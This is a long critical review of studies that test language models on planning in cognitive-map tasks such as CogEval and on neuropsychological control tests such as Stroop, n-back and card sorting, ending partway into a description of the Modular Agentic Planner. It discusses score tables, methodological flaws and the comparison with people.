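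An agent with a successor table stores the rooms it expects to visit separately from the money each room holds. Its row for room 1 lists one visit each to rooms 1, 3 and 5, and its row for room 2 lists one each to rooms 2, 4 and 6. When the chest in room 5 grows, the agent changes one entry in its list of rewards. Multiplying the rows by the new list gives 100 for room 1 and 50 for room 2, so the agent correctly switches to room 1. After the transition change, walking from room 3 to room 6 corrects the row for room 3 but not the row for room 1, which still lists a visit to room 5. The agent computes 10 for room 1 and 50 for room 2, and wrongly stays with room 2.

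A model-based agent has stored where each door leads. It updates two of these connections, works through the routes 1→3→6 and 2→4→5, and calculates their values as 50 and 10.

| Agent | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after reward revaluation | Choice | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after transition revaluation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 50 | Room 2 (wrong) | 10 and 50 | Room 2 (wrong) |
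| Successor table | 100 and 50 | Room 1 (right) | 10 and 50 | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Model-based | 100 and 50 | Room 1 (right) | 50 and 10 | Room 1 (right) |

Together, the two changes distinguish the three agents, provided that an agent does not replay its remembered moves before returning to the lobby. Replaying them could let it correct its entry for room 1.

The test loses much of this power when the rooms exist only in a prompt, because a correct answer is then weak evidence about which of the three methods a language model used. The model reads the old facts and the correction as text instead of building up stored values by walking around, so the test measures whether it can combine them. Both changes also move the best choice from room 2 to room 1, so a model that switched rooms whenever anything changed would be right both times. Raising the smaller prize from $10 to $20 would reveal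 this pattern, because room 2 would remain the best choice. But every revaluation condition that Momennejad and colleagues list requires a new path or policy.

### What the models scored

GPT-4 found nearly all one-step paths but only about half of the three-step ones. The table gives average scores for four of the models, where 1 means every answer was correct.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
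|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step path | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Two-step path | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| n-step path | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Path to the highest reward | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
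| Shortcut through a new door | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Detour without teleportation | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

An n-step path can be as long as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its nodes. If GPT-4's errors at each step had been independent and as frequent as on one-step paths, it would have scored about 0.98 on two-step paths and 0.97 on three-step ones. Its much lower scores suggest that longer routes were difficult beyond accumulated single-step errors, although the averages may mix easy and hard graphs in different proportions.

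The revaluation scores are harder to interpret. An agent with a successor table should do far better after a change of reward than after a change of connections, but GPT-4 scored similarly on the two, with 0.67 and 0.60 respectively. Its lowest score was 0.21, on policy revaluation. In the published descriptions, both policy revaluation and reward revaluation involve a local change in rewards. Reward revaluation also changes the goal and requires a new "path", while policy revaluation requires a new "policy", and the main text has no example prompt for it. If the questions offered two options, 0.21 would be worse than guessing. GPT-4 could have scored that low by often repeating its old answer, but this is conjecture. On paths to the highest reward, GPT-3.5 and davinci-003 both outscored GPT-4, with 0.66 against 0.58.

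In the regression, the graph improved the fit most (a chi-squared statistic of 3,431.53), followed by the model (2,357.87), the task condition (2,080.04) and the domain (458.74). Temperature made no detectable difference. The difficulty of a graph depended heavily on the task. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that the models' performance was not robust.

Size alone does not explain which graphs were hard. The models did worse on the tree of seven nodes than on the corridors with twelve rooms, and worse on the community graph of 15 nodes than on the one of 16, which has more paths between clusters. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the corridors were easy because the prompt laid out each complete route in order. After a change, the model only had to amend one step of a route it could copy. For the more complex graphs, the prompt listed single connections, and the model had to assemble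 the route itself. This explanation is plausible, and a simple test would be to describe the corridors as a shuffled list of doors. If they became hard, copying would be the likely reason for the earlier success, but none of the fifteen conditions includes this comparison.

### Invented connections, loops and needless detours

On the dense community graphs, the models made three characteristic errors. The first was edge hallucination, treating two items as connected when the problem stated no such connection. Over 20 per cent of GPT-4's four-step plans included an invented step. Models also went round in loops when asked for the shortest path. Finally, they sometimes proposed a route of several steps between neighbours, though GPT-4's score of 0.99 on one-step paths implies that it rarely did so.

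The worst result came from a task that required finding the shortest path to a node one cluster away. GPT-4 failed in all 30 runs at temperature 0 and succeeded in at most three runs in 30 at the higher temperatures. Output hardly varies at temperature 0, so those 30 failures are close to one failure repeated. The runs at higher temperatures are therefore better evidence that GPT-4 could not do this task reliably.

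When asked, the same models correctly listed the connections as triples such as (room 1, open door, room 3), but they failed to chain them into a route. Momennejad and colleagues regard this as support for their hypothesis that the models lack a cognitive map. The correct lists make it unlikely that the models simply misread the prompt, but a model can produce such a list by copying one sentence at a time, without a map or a plan. A model that then fails to find a route may lack a representation of how the connections fit together, or it may have one and search it badly. Loops look more like a failure to track visited nodes, which is closer to a control problem. Invented edges fit a missing map better, though a model might also produce one by continuing a route plausibly without checking it. Both errors also appear in studies of reasoning models.

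A supplementary experiment comes closer to testing the map by itself, because it requires no route. Momennejad and colleagues gave GPT-4 graphs of three linked blocks with five nodes each and asked it to divide the nodes into groups with the highest possible modularity. Modularity measures how many more edges fall inside the groups than chance would produce:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²].

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of edges inside a group, d is the total number of edge ends at its nodes, and m is the number of edges in the whole graph. The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to compare GPT-4's grouping with that of the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding such groups. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. They began with each block as a line, which has four of the ten possible edges, and added edges until each block had all ten.

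GPT-4 did poorly on sparse blocks and better as they became denser, the opposite of what one would expect if dense clusters were hard in general. Momennejad and colleagues explain that the task had changed from finding local routes to reasoning about the whole graph, but they still read the failures as a sign that models do not understand the underlying structure. A simpler explanation is that denser groups are easier for any method to find. The improvement also suggests that GPT-4 could pick up some features of a whole graph from a list of its connections.

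### Telling GPT-4 how to search

If a model has the map but searches it badly, a reminder of a good search method might help. Momennejad and colleagues added such reminders to GPT-4's prompts on the community graphs. One described breadth-first search, which examines all nodes one step from the start, then all nodes two steps away, and so on. In the six-room example, it would look at rooms 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. The first route it finds to any node is one of the shortest. The other reminder described depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before backing up.

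The effect of the reminders depended on the task. Both helped GPT-4 count the clusters in a graph at temperatures 0 and 0.5, though they helped less at temperature 1. Both also helped it find shortest paths within a cluster, and breadth-first search at temperature 0 gave the best results. When the target was one cluster away, only breadth-first search at temperature 0.5 helped, and only slightly. The researchers called the effects neither consistent nor monotonic.

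These reminders were mild. GPT-4 was told that it "can try using" the method and was given a general summary of it, but no worked example or instruction to write out each step. Depth-first search was also an odd choice for two of the three tasks, because it does not guarantee the shortest path, a limitation noted in the prompt. So GPT-4 could have carried out the method perfectly and still received a low score.

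Extra chain-of-thought prompts on the shortcut questions had equally erratic effects. GPT-4's score rose from 0.56 to 1.00 when the shortcut was a new door, but fell from 0.54 to 0.50 when it was a teleportation portal. For davinci-003, the prompt for the new door lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.09. Some of this may reflect the wording of the basic question, in which a new room 7 leads directly to room 6 and the model must say which room from the lobby leads to the most money. Room 7 is the shorter route, but room 2 still leads to the same $50.

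### From failure to a missing map

Momennejad and colleagues anticipated the objection that many of the scores were well above zero. They replied that the experiments are not a planning benchmark and that the errors matter more than the averages. They argued that a model that can list the connections but invents others, or goes in circles, has not shown that it understands the structure, even if it answers some questions correctly. On this view, the models "cannot consistently plan", which is a reasonable description of their behaviour on the community graphs. But several features of the tests make it hard to tell whether the models lacked a map.

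Guessing is one of them, because a coin toss gets half of the two-corridor questions right, so a score of 0.58 on such questions would mean little. Larger graphs have more possible answers, which makes a correct guess less likely, but the averages combine all the graphs, and the table of scores gives no chance level for any condition. Without one, the middling scores on rewards, revaluations, shortcuts and detours are hard to interpret, although the 0.99 on one-step paths and the near-total failure between clusters are still clear.

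Failing a revaluation test also does not imply that a system has no model of its environment, since it may have one and not use it well. Momennejad and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which Dreamer v2, MuZero and PlaNet failed to adapt flexibly after a change of reward, although these reinforcement-learning programs learn explicit models of how their environments respond.

The language models also received their information differently from the people in the original experiments. Participants saw images or videos of one state at a time, learned gradually, and took the test only after they showed signs of having learned. The models received the whole structure in words. They did not have to explore or remember it, but they also had no practice, and no one checked that they had learned it before the test began. In the first version of the paper, Momennejad and colleagues wrote that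 their approach "sufficiently addresses these differences". In the proceedings version, they removed that sentence, acknowledged that they had no human results for the same prompts, and left the comparison to future studies.

Their precautions against contamination are less open to dispute. They avoided existing text benchmarks and wrote new prompts based on experiments without text. They also referred GPT-4 to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map, which it could not do. The training data may still have contained relevant material, but prior exposure would mostly have raised the scores, so it is unlikely to explain the failures.

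The researchers also became more cautious in how they presented the result. The preprint, *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), had the subtitle "No Emergent Planning", which the proceedings version omits. The preprint concluded that language models do not have emergent planning capacities, while the closing summary of the proceedings version reports "poor performance".

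### A contemporary comparison with people

*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023) included a human group, which CogEval lacked, but used different tasks. Models read a description of a walk through a grid that named the object at each stop. When the walk returned to a place already visited, the model had to name the object there. In a square of four places, for example, a walker who goes right, up, left and down is back at the first object. The task tests whether the model keeps track of a layout. It requires no planning, because the prompt supplies every move.

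On walks of eight moves, GPT-4 answered correctly 69 per cent of the time on a square grid, 22 per cent on a ring, 20 per cent on a triangular grid and 5 per cent on a hexagonal one. Guessing among the places visited would give 12.5 per cent. The 18 people in the analysis scored 90, 78, 58 and 41 per cent respectively. Over all the questions, the people scored 0.67 and GPT-4 scored 0.29. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because Yamada and colleagues gave them 30 minutes for 14 questions, excluded five others who failed attention checks, and instructed GPT-4 to answer without any explanation.

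People with a normal hippocampus and prefrontal cortex answered fewer than half of the hexagon questions correctly, so a low score on a verbal navigation task is not enough to show that a cognitive map is missing. Like the models, they did much better on some layouts than on others. The uneven performance across graphs that Momennejad and colleagues count against the models in CogEval may therefore be partly due to the tasks.

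Yamada and colleagues also examined GPT-4's errors, which are more direct evidence about whether it forms a map. In one version, they listed all nine objects of a square grid row by row before the walk began, so each object came three places after the one directly above it. GPT-4's wrong answers peaked at three and six places from the correct object in the text, which correspond to one and two rows away in the grid. If GPT-4 had treated the grid as a simple list, wrong answers should have become steadily rarer with distance in the text. This suggests that GPT-4 represented some of the two-dimensional layout.

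On triangular and hexagonal grids, the errors did not cluster around the correct place, and on the hexagonal grid GPT-4 often named the first object of the walk. Yamada and colleagues think that tables, city grids and maze-programming exercises in the training text may have made square grids familiar. In a regression on 6,100 of GPT-4's answers, each additional move cut the odds of success by about 29 per cent, while the number of edges in the map had no detectable effect.

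These results suggest that Momennejad and colleagues were too general when they concluded that the models of 2023 had "limited to no cognitive map capacities". GPT-4 seems to have had a rough map of some familiar layouts and little or no map of others. The two studies don't conflict on planning, since Yamada and colleagues never asked a model to choose a route.

### Discrepancies in the published record

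The CogEval paper also contains inconsistencies that limit how far its exact numbers can be trusted. The abstract names eight models, the methods section mentions ten, and the table of scores has nine columns under a caption that says ten. The extra column is for Pythia-20b, which is missing from the list of models. The caption also describes the scores as agreement with the Leiden algorithm, a measure that applies only to the supplementary experiment on clusters. It calls the second number in each cell a standard error, but these numbers are almost certainly standard deviations. For GPT-4's reward revaluation, the mean score is 0.67 and the second number is 0.40. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean have a standard deviation of at most about 0.47, so a standard error of 0.40 would require only one or two observations.

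The paper is also inconsistent about the domains. The main text lists object relations among them, but the regression covers only numbered rooms, unordered places and social ties. The chi-squared statistic for the domain is 304.06 in the running text but 458.74 in the accompanying table. In the supplement, Momennejad and colleagues report 7,247.30 for the graph and 689.36 for the model. The graph ranks first in both the supplement and the main paper, but the model ranks below the task condition in the supplement and above it in the main paper. The supplement also lists Alpaca-7B as the baseline for comparing models, yet reports a coefficient for it.

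Each combination of model, temperature, graph, domain and condition had between 1 and 30 runs, with an average of 7.1. Logistic regression can handle unequal numbers of runs but cannot replace the missing information, so averages for models with single runs are unreliable. Bard, for instance, scored 0.05 on one-step paths and 0.25 on two-step ones. Repeated answers to the same prompt are also not independent, and the researchers selected and tested the predictors on the same data. Both problems tend to make p-values too small. They do not cast doubt on GPT-4's decline with path length or on the invented edges, but small differences between conditions or models deserve little confidence.

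### Later models

A limited search found no rerun of the CogEval prompts on models released between 2024 and 2026. Webb, Mondal and Momennejad used CogEval graphs to test the Modular Agentic Planner, but that measures GPT-4 with added components. The closest later work is a separate benchmark called SPACE. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) answers its title question with "Not yet". SPACE tests the mapping of large environments, reasoning about the shapes and layouts of objects, and spatial attention and memory, with many tasks presented in both text and images. The paper appeared at a conference in early 2025, so its conclusion does not extend to the reasoning models that followed. The CogEval prompts are public, and running them on a current model and a group of human readers would supply the missing comparisons with newer models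 and with people.

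## Neuropsychological tests of cognitive control

A wrong route in CogEval could mean that a model had no map or that it searched the map badly. Neuropsychologists examine control with simpler tests, with no route to find and hardly any environment to learn. Clinicians have long given these tests to people with suspected prefrontal damage. Three that researchers have adapted for language models are the Stroop task, the n-back task and the Wisconsin card sorting test.

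### The tests in people

In the Stroop task, participants name the ink colour of a printed word. The word BLUE in blue ink is a congruent trial. In yellow ink it is an incongruent trial, because the habit of reading suggests "blue" but the correct answer is "yellow". *Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that comparing the two kinds of trial is a standard way to assess control. Healthy adults rarely get incongruent trials wrong but take longer over them, so psychologists mainly measure the delay. People with prefrontal damage tend to be slower still and to make more errors.

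In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time and the participant reports whether each matches the letter n places earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are B, F, B, B, the third letter is a match but the fourth is not, because the letter two places before it is F. Psychologists call the fourth letter a lure because it matches a recent letter in the wrong position. The participant has to hold two letters in mind, discard the older one at every step and resist the lures. Prefrontal activity rises with n, and damage to the prefrontal cortex tends to lower scores.

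The card sorting test typically has four key cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The participant places each new card under one of them and learns only whether the choice was right. Suppose the rule has been colour for ten cards and changes to shape without warning. The next card shows three green circles. The participant puts it under the green stars and hears "wrong". This error was unavoidable, but the feedback rules out colour. The card after that shows four red stars. A participant who now tries number puts it under the four blue circles, hears "wrong" again, and can infer that the rule is shape.

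Going back to colour at this point would be a perseverative error. Such errors are a classic sign of prefrontal damage but not proof of it, because other brain damage and schizophrenia can also lower scores.

### What changes for a model

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models and compared the answers with published human data. Their Stroop prompts state a word and a colour label, such as the word BLUE with the label "yellow", and the model has to give the label. Both items are words, so reading's advantage over naming ink colours largely disappears. The model also has no time limit, and there are no reaction times to analyse.

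In their n-back task, all earlier letters and answers stay in the prompt. In card sorting, the researcher usually describes the cards in words or shows them as an image, then tells the model after each choice whether it was correct. The earlier choices stay visible here too, but the researcher never states the rule, so the model still has to infer it.

### Stroop trials and Stroop lists

In CogBattery, conflict reduced the models' accuracy much more than people's. The models' average accuracy fell from 93 per cent on congruent trials to 56 per cent on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 98 to 93 per cent. On incongruent trials, the models answered with the word itself 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

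The smaller models account for most of this weakness. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only about 4 percentage points more than it does in people (95 per cent interval −3 to 14). None of the nine wrote out reasoning before answering. Stroop interference can evidently shrink a great deal without a separate control module or a chain of thought, at least when the model sees one item at a time.

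Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, reported that leading models failed a visual Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2026, and Digital Today identifies the models as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Patel told PsyPost that human attention has three overlapping systems (alerting, orienting and executive control) and that the team wanted to know whether language models have all three. The published abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, starts from the premise that transformers lack an explicit architecture for executive control.

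That premise is true of the standard design, but it does not show that the missing architecture caused the failures. A long list also requires the model to keep its place among many similar items and to read them all from an image. Both models date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model. Reasoning models are transformers too, so a claim about the architecture would have to cover them.

### Memory tests with the answers on the page

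Dongyu Gong, Xingchen Wan and Dingmin Wang gave ChatGPT verbal and spatial n-back tasks in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2024). Its performance fell as n rose from 1 to 3, which they compared to the limited capacity of human working memory. The two limits look similar but can hardly have the same cause. People do worse at higher n partly because they forget old letters or mix them up, while a model can consult every letter in its context.

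Such models have no trouble with plain storage. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to repeat strings of digits, and all six were nearly perfect even with 50 digits, while people manage about seven. A model's n-back score therefore depends on whether it understands the instruction, finds the right earlier position and compares the two letters correctly. Hou and colleagues cite work by Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis showing that failures can come from misunderstanding the task.

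Errors in CogBattery fit this explanation. In the 2-back task, the models reported a match for 33 per cent of non-matching letters that were not lures, compared with 7 per cent for people. The models accepted true matches only 5 percentage points more often than lures, while the difference for people was 37 points. Models with 27 billion parameters or more made false alarms at least as often as smaller models.

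Written reasoning appeared to help. Three of the 54 models produced a chain of thought before answering: Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 14 billion. The two DeepSeek models learned by imitating the reasoning of the full R1, so they are reasoning models only in a loose sense. Only these three models separated matches from lures better than people do, and only they reached 80 per cent accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally. Three models are a small sample, and they differ from the others in training as well as in how they answer. Still, they outperformed models many times their size on a task where writing down the positions clearly helps.

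*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a different memory test to measure how much it helps people to see their past moves. Tokens are hidden in boxes, and the participant opens one box at a time, trying not to return to any that must be empty. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses free of avoidable errors. Eleven young adults averaged 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see them.

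The second figure is the fairer comparison for a language model. On the hard text version, with 12 boxes and two kinds of token, people with the history scored 0.97. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00, o4-mini 0.81 and GLM-4.5V 0.54. The two weaker models had all the information they needed but failed to work out which boxes remained possible, which is a failure to use information rather than to retain it.

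### Card sorting with and without written reasoning

De Langis and colleagues also gave their six models a text version of card sorting with 102 cards and 30 variants of the prompt. The models had to answer immediately. They sorted between 27 and 44 per cent of the cards correctly. Guessing among the four options gives 25 per cent, and people typically reach 70 to 80 per cent. Accuracy fell over the course of the conversation. Qwen2-7B was right on 44 per cent of cards and followed the previous rule on another 50 per cent, so it usually sorted by a genuine feature but did not use the feedback to decide which one.

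The researchers excluded reasoning models and chains of thought because the human experiments they were copying call for fast responses. That makes sense for a speeded task, but the clinical card sorting test has no time limit, so a person can think about the rule before placing each card.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, compared both ways of answering in the same models. They used 64 cards, changed the rule after ten correct answers in a row and repeated each condition ten times. The table gives the average number of rules completed. Thirty healthy adults completed an average of 4.7.

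| Model | Image, immediate answer | Text, immediate answer | Image, chain of thought | Text, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

When asked to reason step by step, all three models went from almost complete failure to about the human level on text cards. Their weights were the same in both conditions, so the failure without this prompt cannot have been due to an inability to switch rules. The chain of thought probably helps by letting a model state its current guess about the rule, compare it with the feedback and carry the result forward. Claude made 6.3 perseverative errors per run in the best condition. It completed five rules, so up to five of these were the unavoidable error on the first card after a rule change.

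The models may have memorised the test, since it is famous. Hao and colleagues therefore replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that varied in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons, and got similar results. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. The standard prompt told the models that the rule would never combine features. Without that sentence, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's fell only to 4.7. Gemini and GPT-4o thus succeeded partly because the prompt had ruled out some of the possible rules.

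Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning switched on. Their version of the card-sorting test changes the rule after five correct answers in a row. Completing a rule in g cards earns 5/g points, and the final score is the average over all rules. With three possible rules and unambiguous cards, a flawless sorter needs six or seven cards to complete a rule after a change, and so averages about 0.77. Humans averaged 0.78 without the history and 0.84 with it, which is about as high as careful elimination can reach. On text cards, the strongest models matched or exceeded the human range.

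Weaker models still had trouble when the cards came as images. They made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had already excluded. These are failures of control in the ordinary sense. Automatic notes restating the current situation tended to help on the hardest image version, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

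### How much of the failure is visual

Hao and colleagues checked whether their models could read the cards. Claude identified every colour, shape and number correctly but completed only 0.1 rules when given images and no chain of thought, so misreading the cards does not explain that failure. GPT-4o recognised the features almost perfectly but nearly always counted six cards where there were five. Such errors may explain part of the gap between image and text performance that remained when the models could use chain of thought.

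In the hidden-token test, vision mattered much more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 on the hard text version and 0.005 on the hard image version. Of its 144 guesses per run with images, about 83 named boxes that did not exist and another 44 could not be read as answers. The test does not measure control in a model that cannot name a box on the grid.

GPT-5 scored 0.63 with hard images, 0.99 when the researchers added text, and 1.00 with text alone. Because the text added nothing new about the state of the boxes, Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to manipulate information they already have. This is unconvincing for GPT-5, because its perfect score with text alone shows that it could update the state and avoid unnecessary guesses. The more natural explanation is that it had trouble reading the state from the images. People did about equally well with images and text.

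### Models built for immediate decisions

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) reports some of the most recent card sorting results, mainly for "System One" decision models, which return one choice from a fixed list in a single call and write no reasoning. These models are meant for quick jobs inside larger programs, such as routing a request. Dengzhe Hou, who also led the CogBattery study, tested five of them, with three ordinary or behaviour-trained language models for comparison. The study's low scores are weak evidence about reasoning models.

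The seven open models chose the right card 25 to 32 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. People scored only 50 per cent on this version, well below the figures from other studies, so accuracies from different versions of the test are not comparable. The most accurate open model, Nox, applied the previous, now wrong, rule on 33 per cent of trials, against 7 per cent for people. Laya did so on only 15 per cent of trials, close to the 17 per cent that random choice produces, and its accuracy was barely better than chance. A low rate of perseveration can therefore mean that a model never followed a rule.

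Hou then compared these systems with Claude models that could reason before answering. On the same 74 decisions, the Claude models got 64 to 66 per cent right and the open models 19 to 43 per cent. The decisions come from only two participants' sessions, and the methods for extracting answers differed, but the gap is large enough to show that the text version can be learned from feedback. Letting a model write before choosing was not enough to improve its accuracy. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 26 per cent when it wrote free text first and 31 per cent when it answered directly. About a sixth of its free-text responses were invalid.

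Another S1CogBench task also shows that memory scores can be hard to interpret. Participants learn by trial and error which of three responses belongs to each of several pictures. People's accuracy drops by 12.7 percentage points when the number of pictures rises from two to six. A simulated learner that sees the same history and never forgets does not show this drop, so the human drop reflects the limits of memory. Two of the language models showed a drop close to the human one even though their prompts contained the complete history, so theirs must have a cause other than forgetting in the ordinary sense.

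### Whether the tests measure one ability in a model

When a person does badly on several control tests, a psychologist may infer a common weakness, but this inference is less secure for language models. Haznitrama and colleagues compared card sorting with a task-switching test, in which a model answers a question of one type after a conversation about another, such as an algebra problem after film reviews. Task-switching scores ranged from 0.64 for GLM-4.5V to 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro, but their correlation with scores on the hard text version of card sorting was only 0.24. Because this figure comes from only ten models, the true correlation could be much higher or zero.

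Hou and colleagues, who had more data, found that n-back and digit span scores correlated at 0.08 across models, compared with 0.32 in people. Stroop and digit span scores correlated at 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people. They also tested whether a model's scores on some tests of control, memory or social reasoning helped predict its score on another test from the same group. These standard psychological groups did not predict reliably better than random groupings, about 15 per cent of which did at least as well. A low Stroop score is evidence that a model handles that kind of conflict badly, but it is weak evidence of a general deficit in control that would also impair its planning.

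### A dementia screening test for chatbots

Clinical test batteries give even stronger reason for caution. In *Age against the machine* (*BMJ*, Christmas issue, December 2024), Roy Dayan, Benjamin Uliel and Gal Koplewitz gave leading chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test doctors use to screen for early dementia. A score of 26 or more out of 30 usually counts as normal. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude 25, and Gemini 1.0 only 16. All did poorly on visual and executive items such as drawing a clock or connecting numbers and letters in alternating order. In an additional Stroop test, only GPT-4o succeeded on the incongruent trials.

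The threshold of 26 is useful because it separates people with mild impairment from healthy people reasonably well. Interpreting it relies on extensive knowledge of how human abilities decline together in disease. A patient who can no longer draw a clock has usually lost an ability, whereas a chatbot may never have learned to draw. The total also combines points for memory, language, drawing, attention and knowing the date and place, so two systems can get the same score for unrelated reasons. Failures on individual items are informative about the models of 2024, but a diagnosis of "mild cognitive impairment" has no clear meaning for them.

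### From human-like scores to human-like mechanisms

Human-like scores can also lead researchers to credit a machine with too much. Hao and colleagues asked their models to role-play people with impaired control. When the prompt described impaired inhibition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 1.5 rules instead of 5.0, and its perseverative errors doubled from 6.3 to 12.8. Only the prompt had changed, and the researchers acknowledge that such role-play may reflect stereotypes of patients. They nevertheless suggest that the models may have an architecture for switching rules similar to the brain's, because the errors resembled those of patients. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call this kind of inference the "ascription fallacy", in which researchers take a machine that produces the same output as people and explain its output with the theory that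 explains the human output.

Da Pelo and colleagues mainly criticize Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well across many tasks, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that it was trained to match human choices. Many different mechanisms could produce that match, including ones that exploit statistical regularities in the data. Centaur's internal activity also became more similar to human brain activity during training, but they point out that this similarity can arise from shared features of the task.

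The two-step task is a standard test of model-based choice in people. The participant's first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. If a reward follows a rare transition, a model-free chooser repeats the first choice because it was rewarded, while a model-based chooser switches to the option that more often leads to the rewarding stage. Da Pelo and colleagues found that language models without Centaur's special training could predict human choices about as well as Centaur when a retrieval system supplied information about the task. Some of the differences were not statistically significant, which does not show that the models are equivalent. But the result undermines the idea that a good fit to human choices indicates Centaur's particular mechanism.

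S1CogBench gives an example of a model that predicts people's choices well but doesn't behave like them. Minitaur, a smaller relative of Centaur, was almost the best open model at predicting human choices in a gambling task, although its training data included other participants from the same experiment. In another task, where the better of two options changed from time to time, Minitaur picked the same option on all 800 trials.

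The critique applies more to claims that models are human-like than to claims about what they can do. A model that infers a hidden rule, follows it and drops it when the feedback changes has exercised control in the functional sense, though Da Pelo and colleagues would also want structural similarity before calling that control cognitive.

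## Experiments that add a planner or a written map to a language model

Researchers can test what a language model lacks by adding the part that is supposedly missing and checking whether the model then succeeds. This is more direct than relying on a low test score, which does not identify the missing part. Researchers have tried this for both prefrontal control and cognitive maps, the two halves of the argument from the brain. One group added a controller around GPT-4, and another trained a model to write out a map before choosing a route.

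### How the Modular Agentic Planner works

The controller is the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). Mondal, Webb and colleagues first presented it in 2023 in *A Prefrontal Cortex-inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models*, and *Nature Communications* published the final version in 2025. MAP has six modules, coordinated by an ordinary program. All six use the same model, GPT-4, but each has its own instructions and usually two or three worked examples.

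| Module | What it returns | Proposed counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | A subgoal on the way to the goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Two possible next moves | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
| Monitor | Whether a move obeys the rules and, if not, why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | The state that a move would produce | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | An estimate of how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
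| Orchestrator | Whether the goal or subgoal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

One of the test problems was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues disguised it so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of the puzzle in its training text. Their version has numbers in three lists, A, B and C. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to a list where it is larger than every number already there. The goal is to get 0, 1 and 2 in order in list C.

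Suppose A holds 1, B holds 0 and C holds 2. The 0 has to reach C first, but the 2 is in its way. The TaskDecomposer's prompt describes this reasoning back from the goal, so the module should return the subgoal A = [1, 2], B = [0], C = [].

The program then starts the proposal loop. The Actor might suggest two moves, 0 to C and 2 to A. The Monitor rejects the first because 0 is smaller than 2, and the program passes the reason back to the Actor. The Actor then suggests moving 1 to B, which is legal. The loop ends when the program has two different legal moves, or after ten rounds with the Monitor.

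The program then runs the tree search. The Predictor outputs A = [1, 2], B = [0], C = [] for moving 2 to A. The Orchestrator identifies this as the subgoal, so the program searches no further along that branch. Moving 1 to B gives A = [], B = [0, 1], C = [2], so the program searches one move deeper. It runs the proposal loop again, and the Evaluator estimates how far each resulting state is from the subgoal. No single move after moving 1 to B reaches the subgoal, so if the estimates are accurate, the program chooses to move 2 to A. In most of the experiments, it considered two moves at each of two levels and took the first move on the way to the best state it found.

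The program then repeats the cycle with the final goal, which needs four more moves: 0 to C, 2 to B, 1 to C and 2 to C. After each move, the Orchestrator compares the predicted state with the goal. The program outputs the plan only when the two match or the plan reaches ten moves. This counts as planning because every intermediate state is a prediction.

### Results with GPT-4

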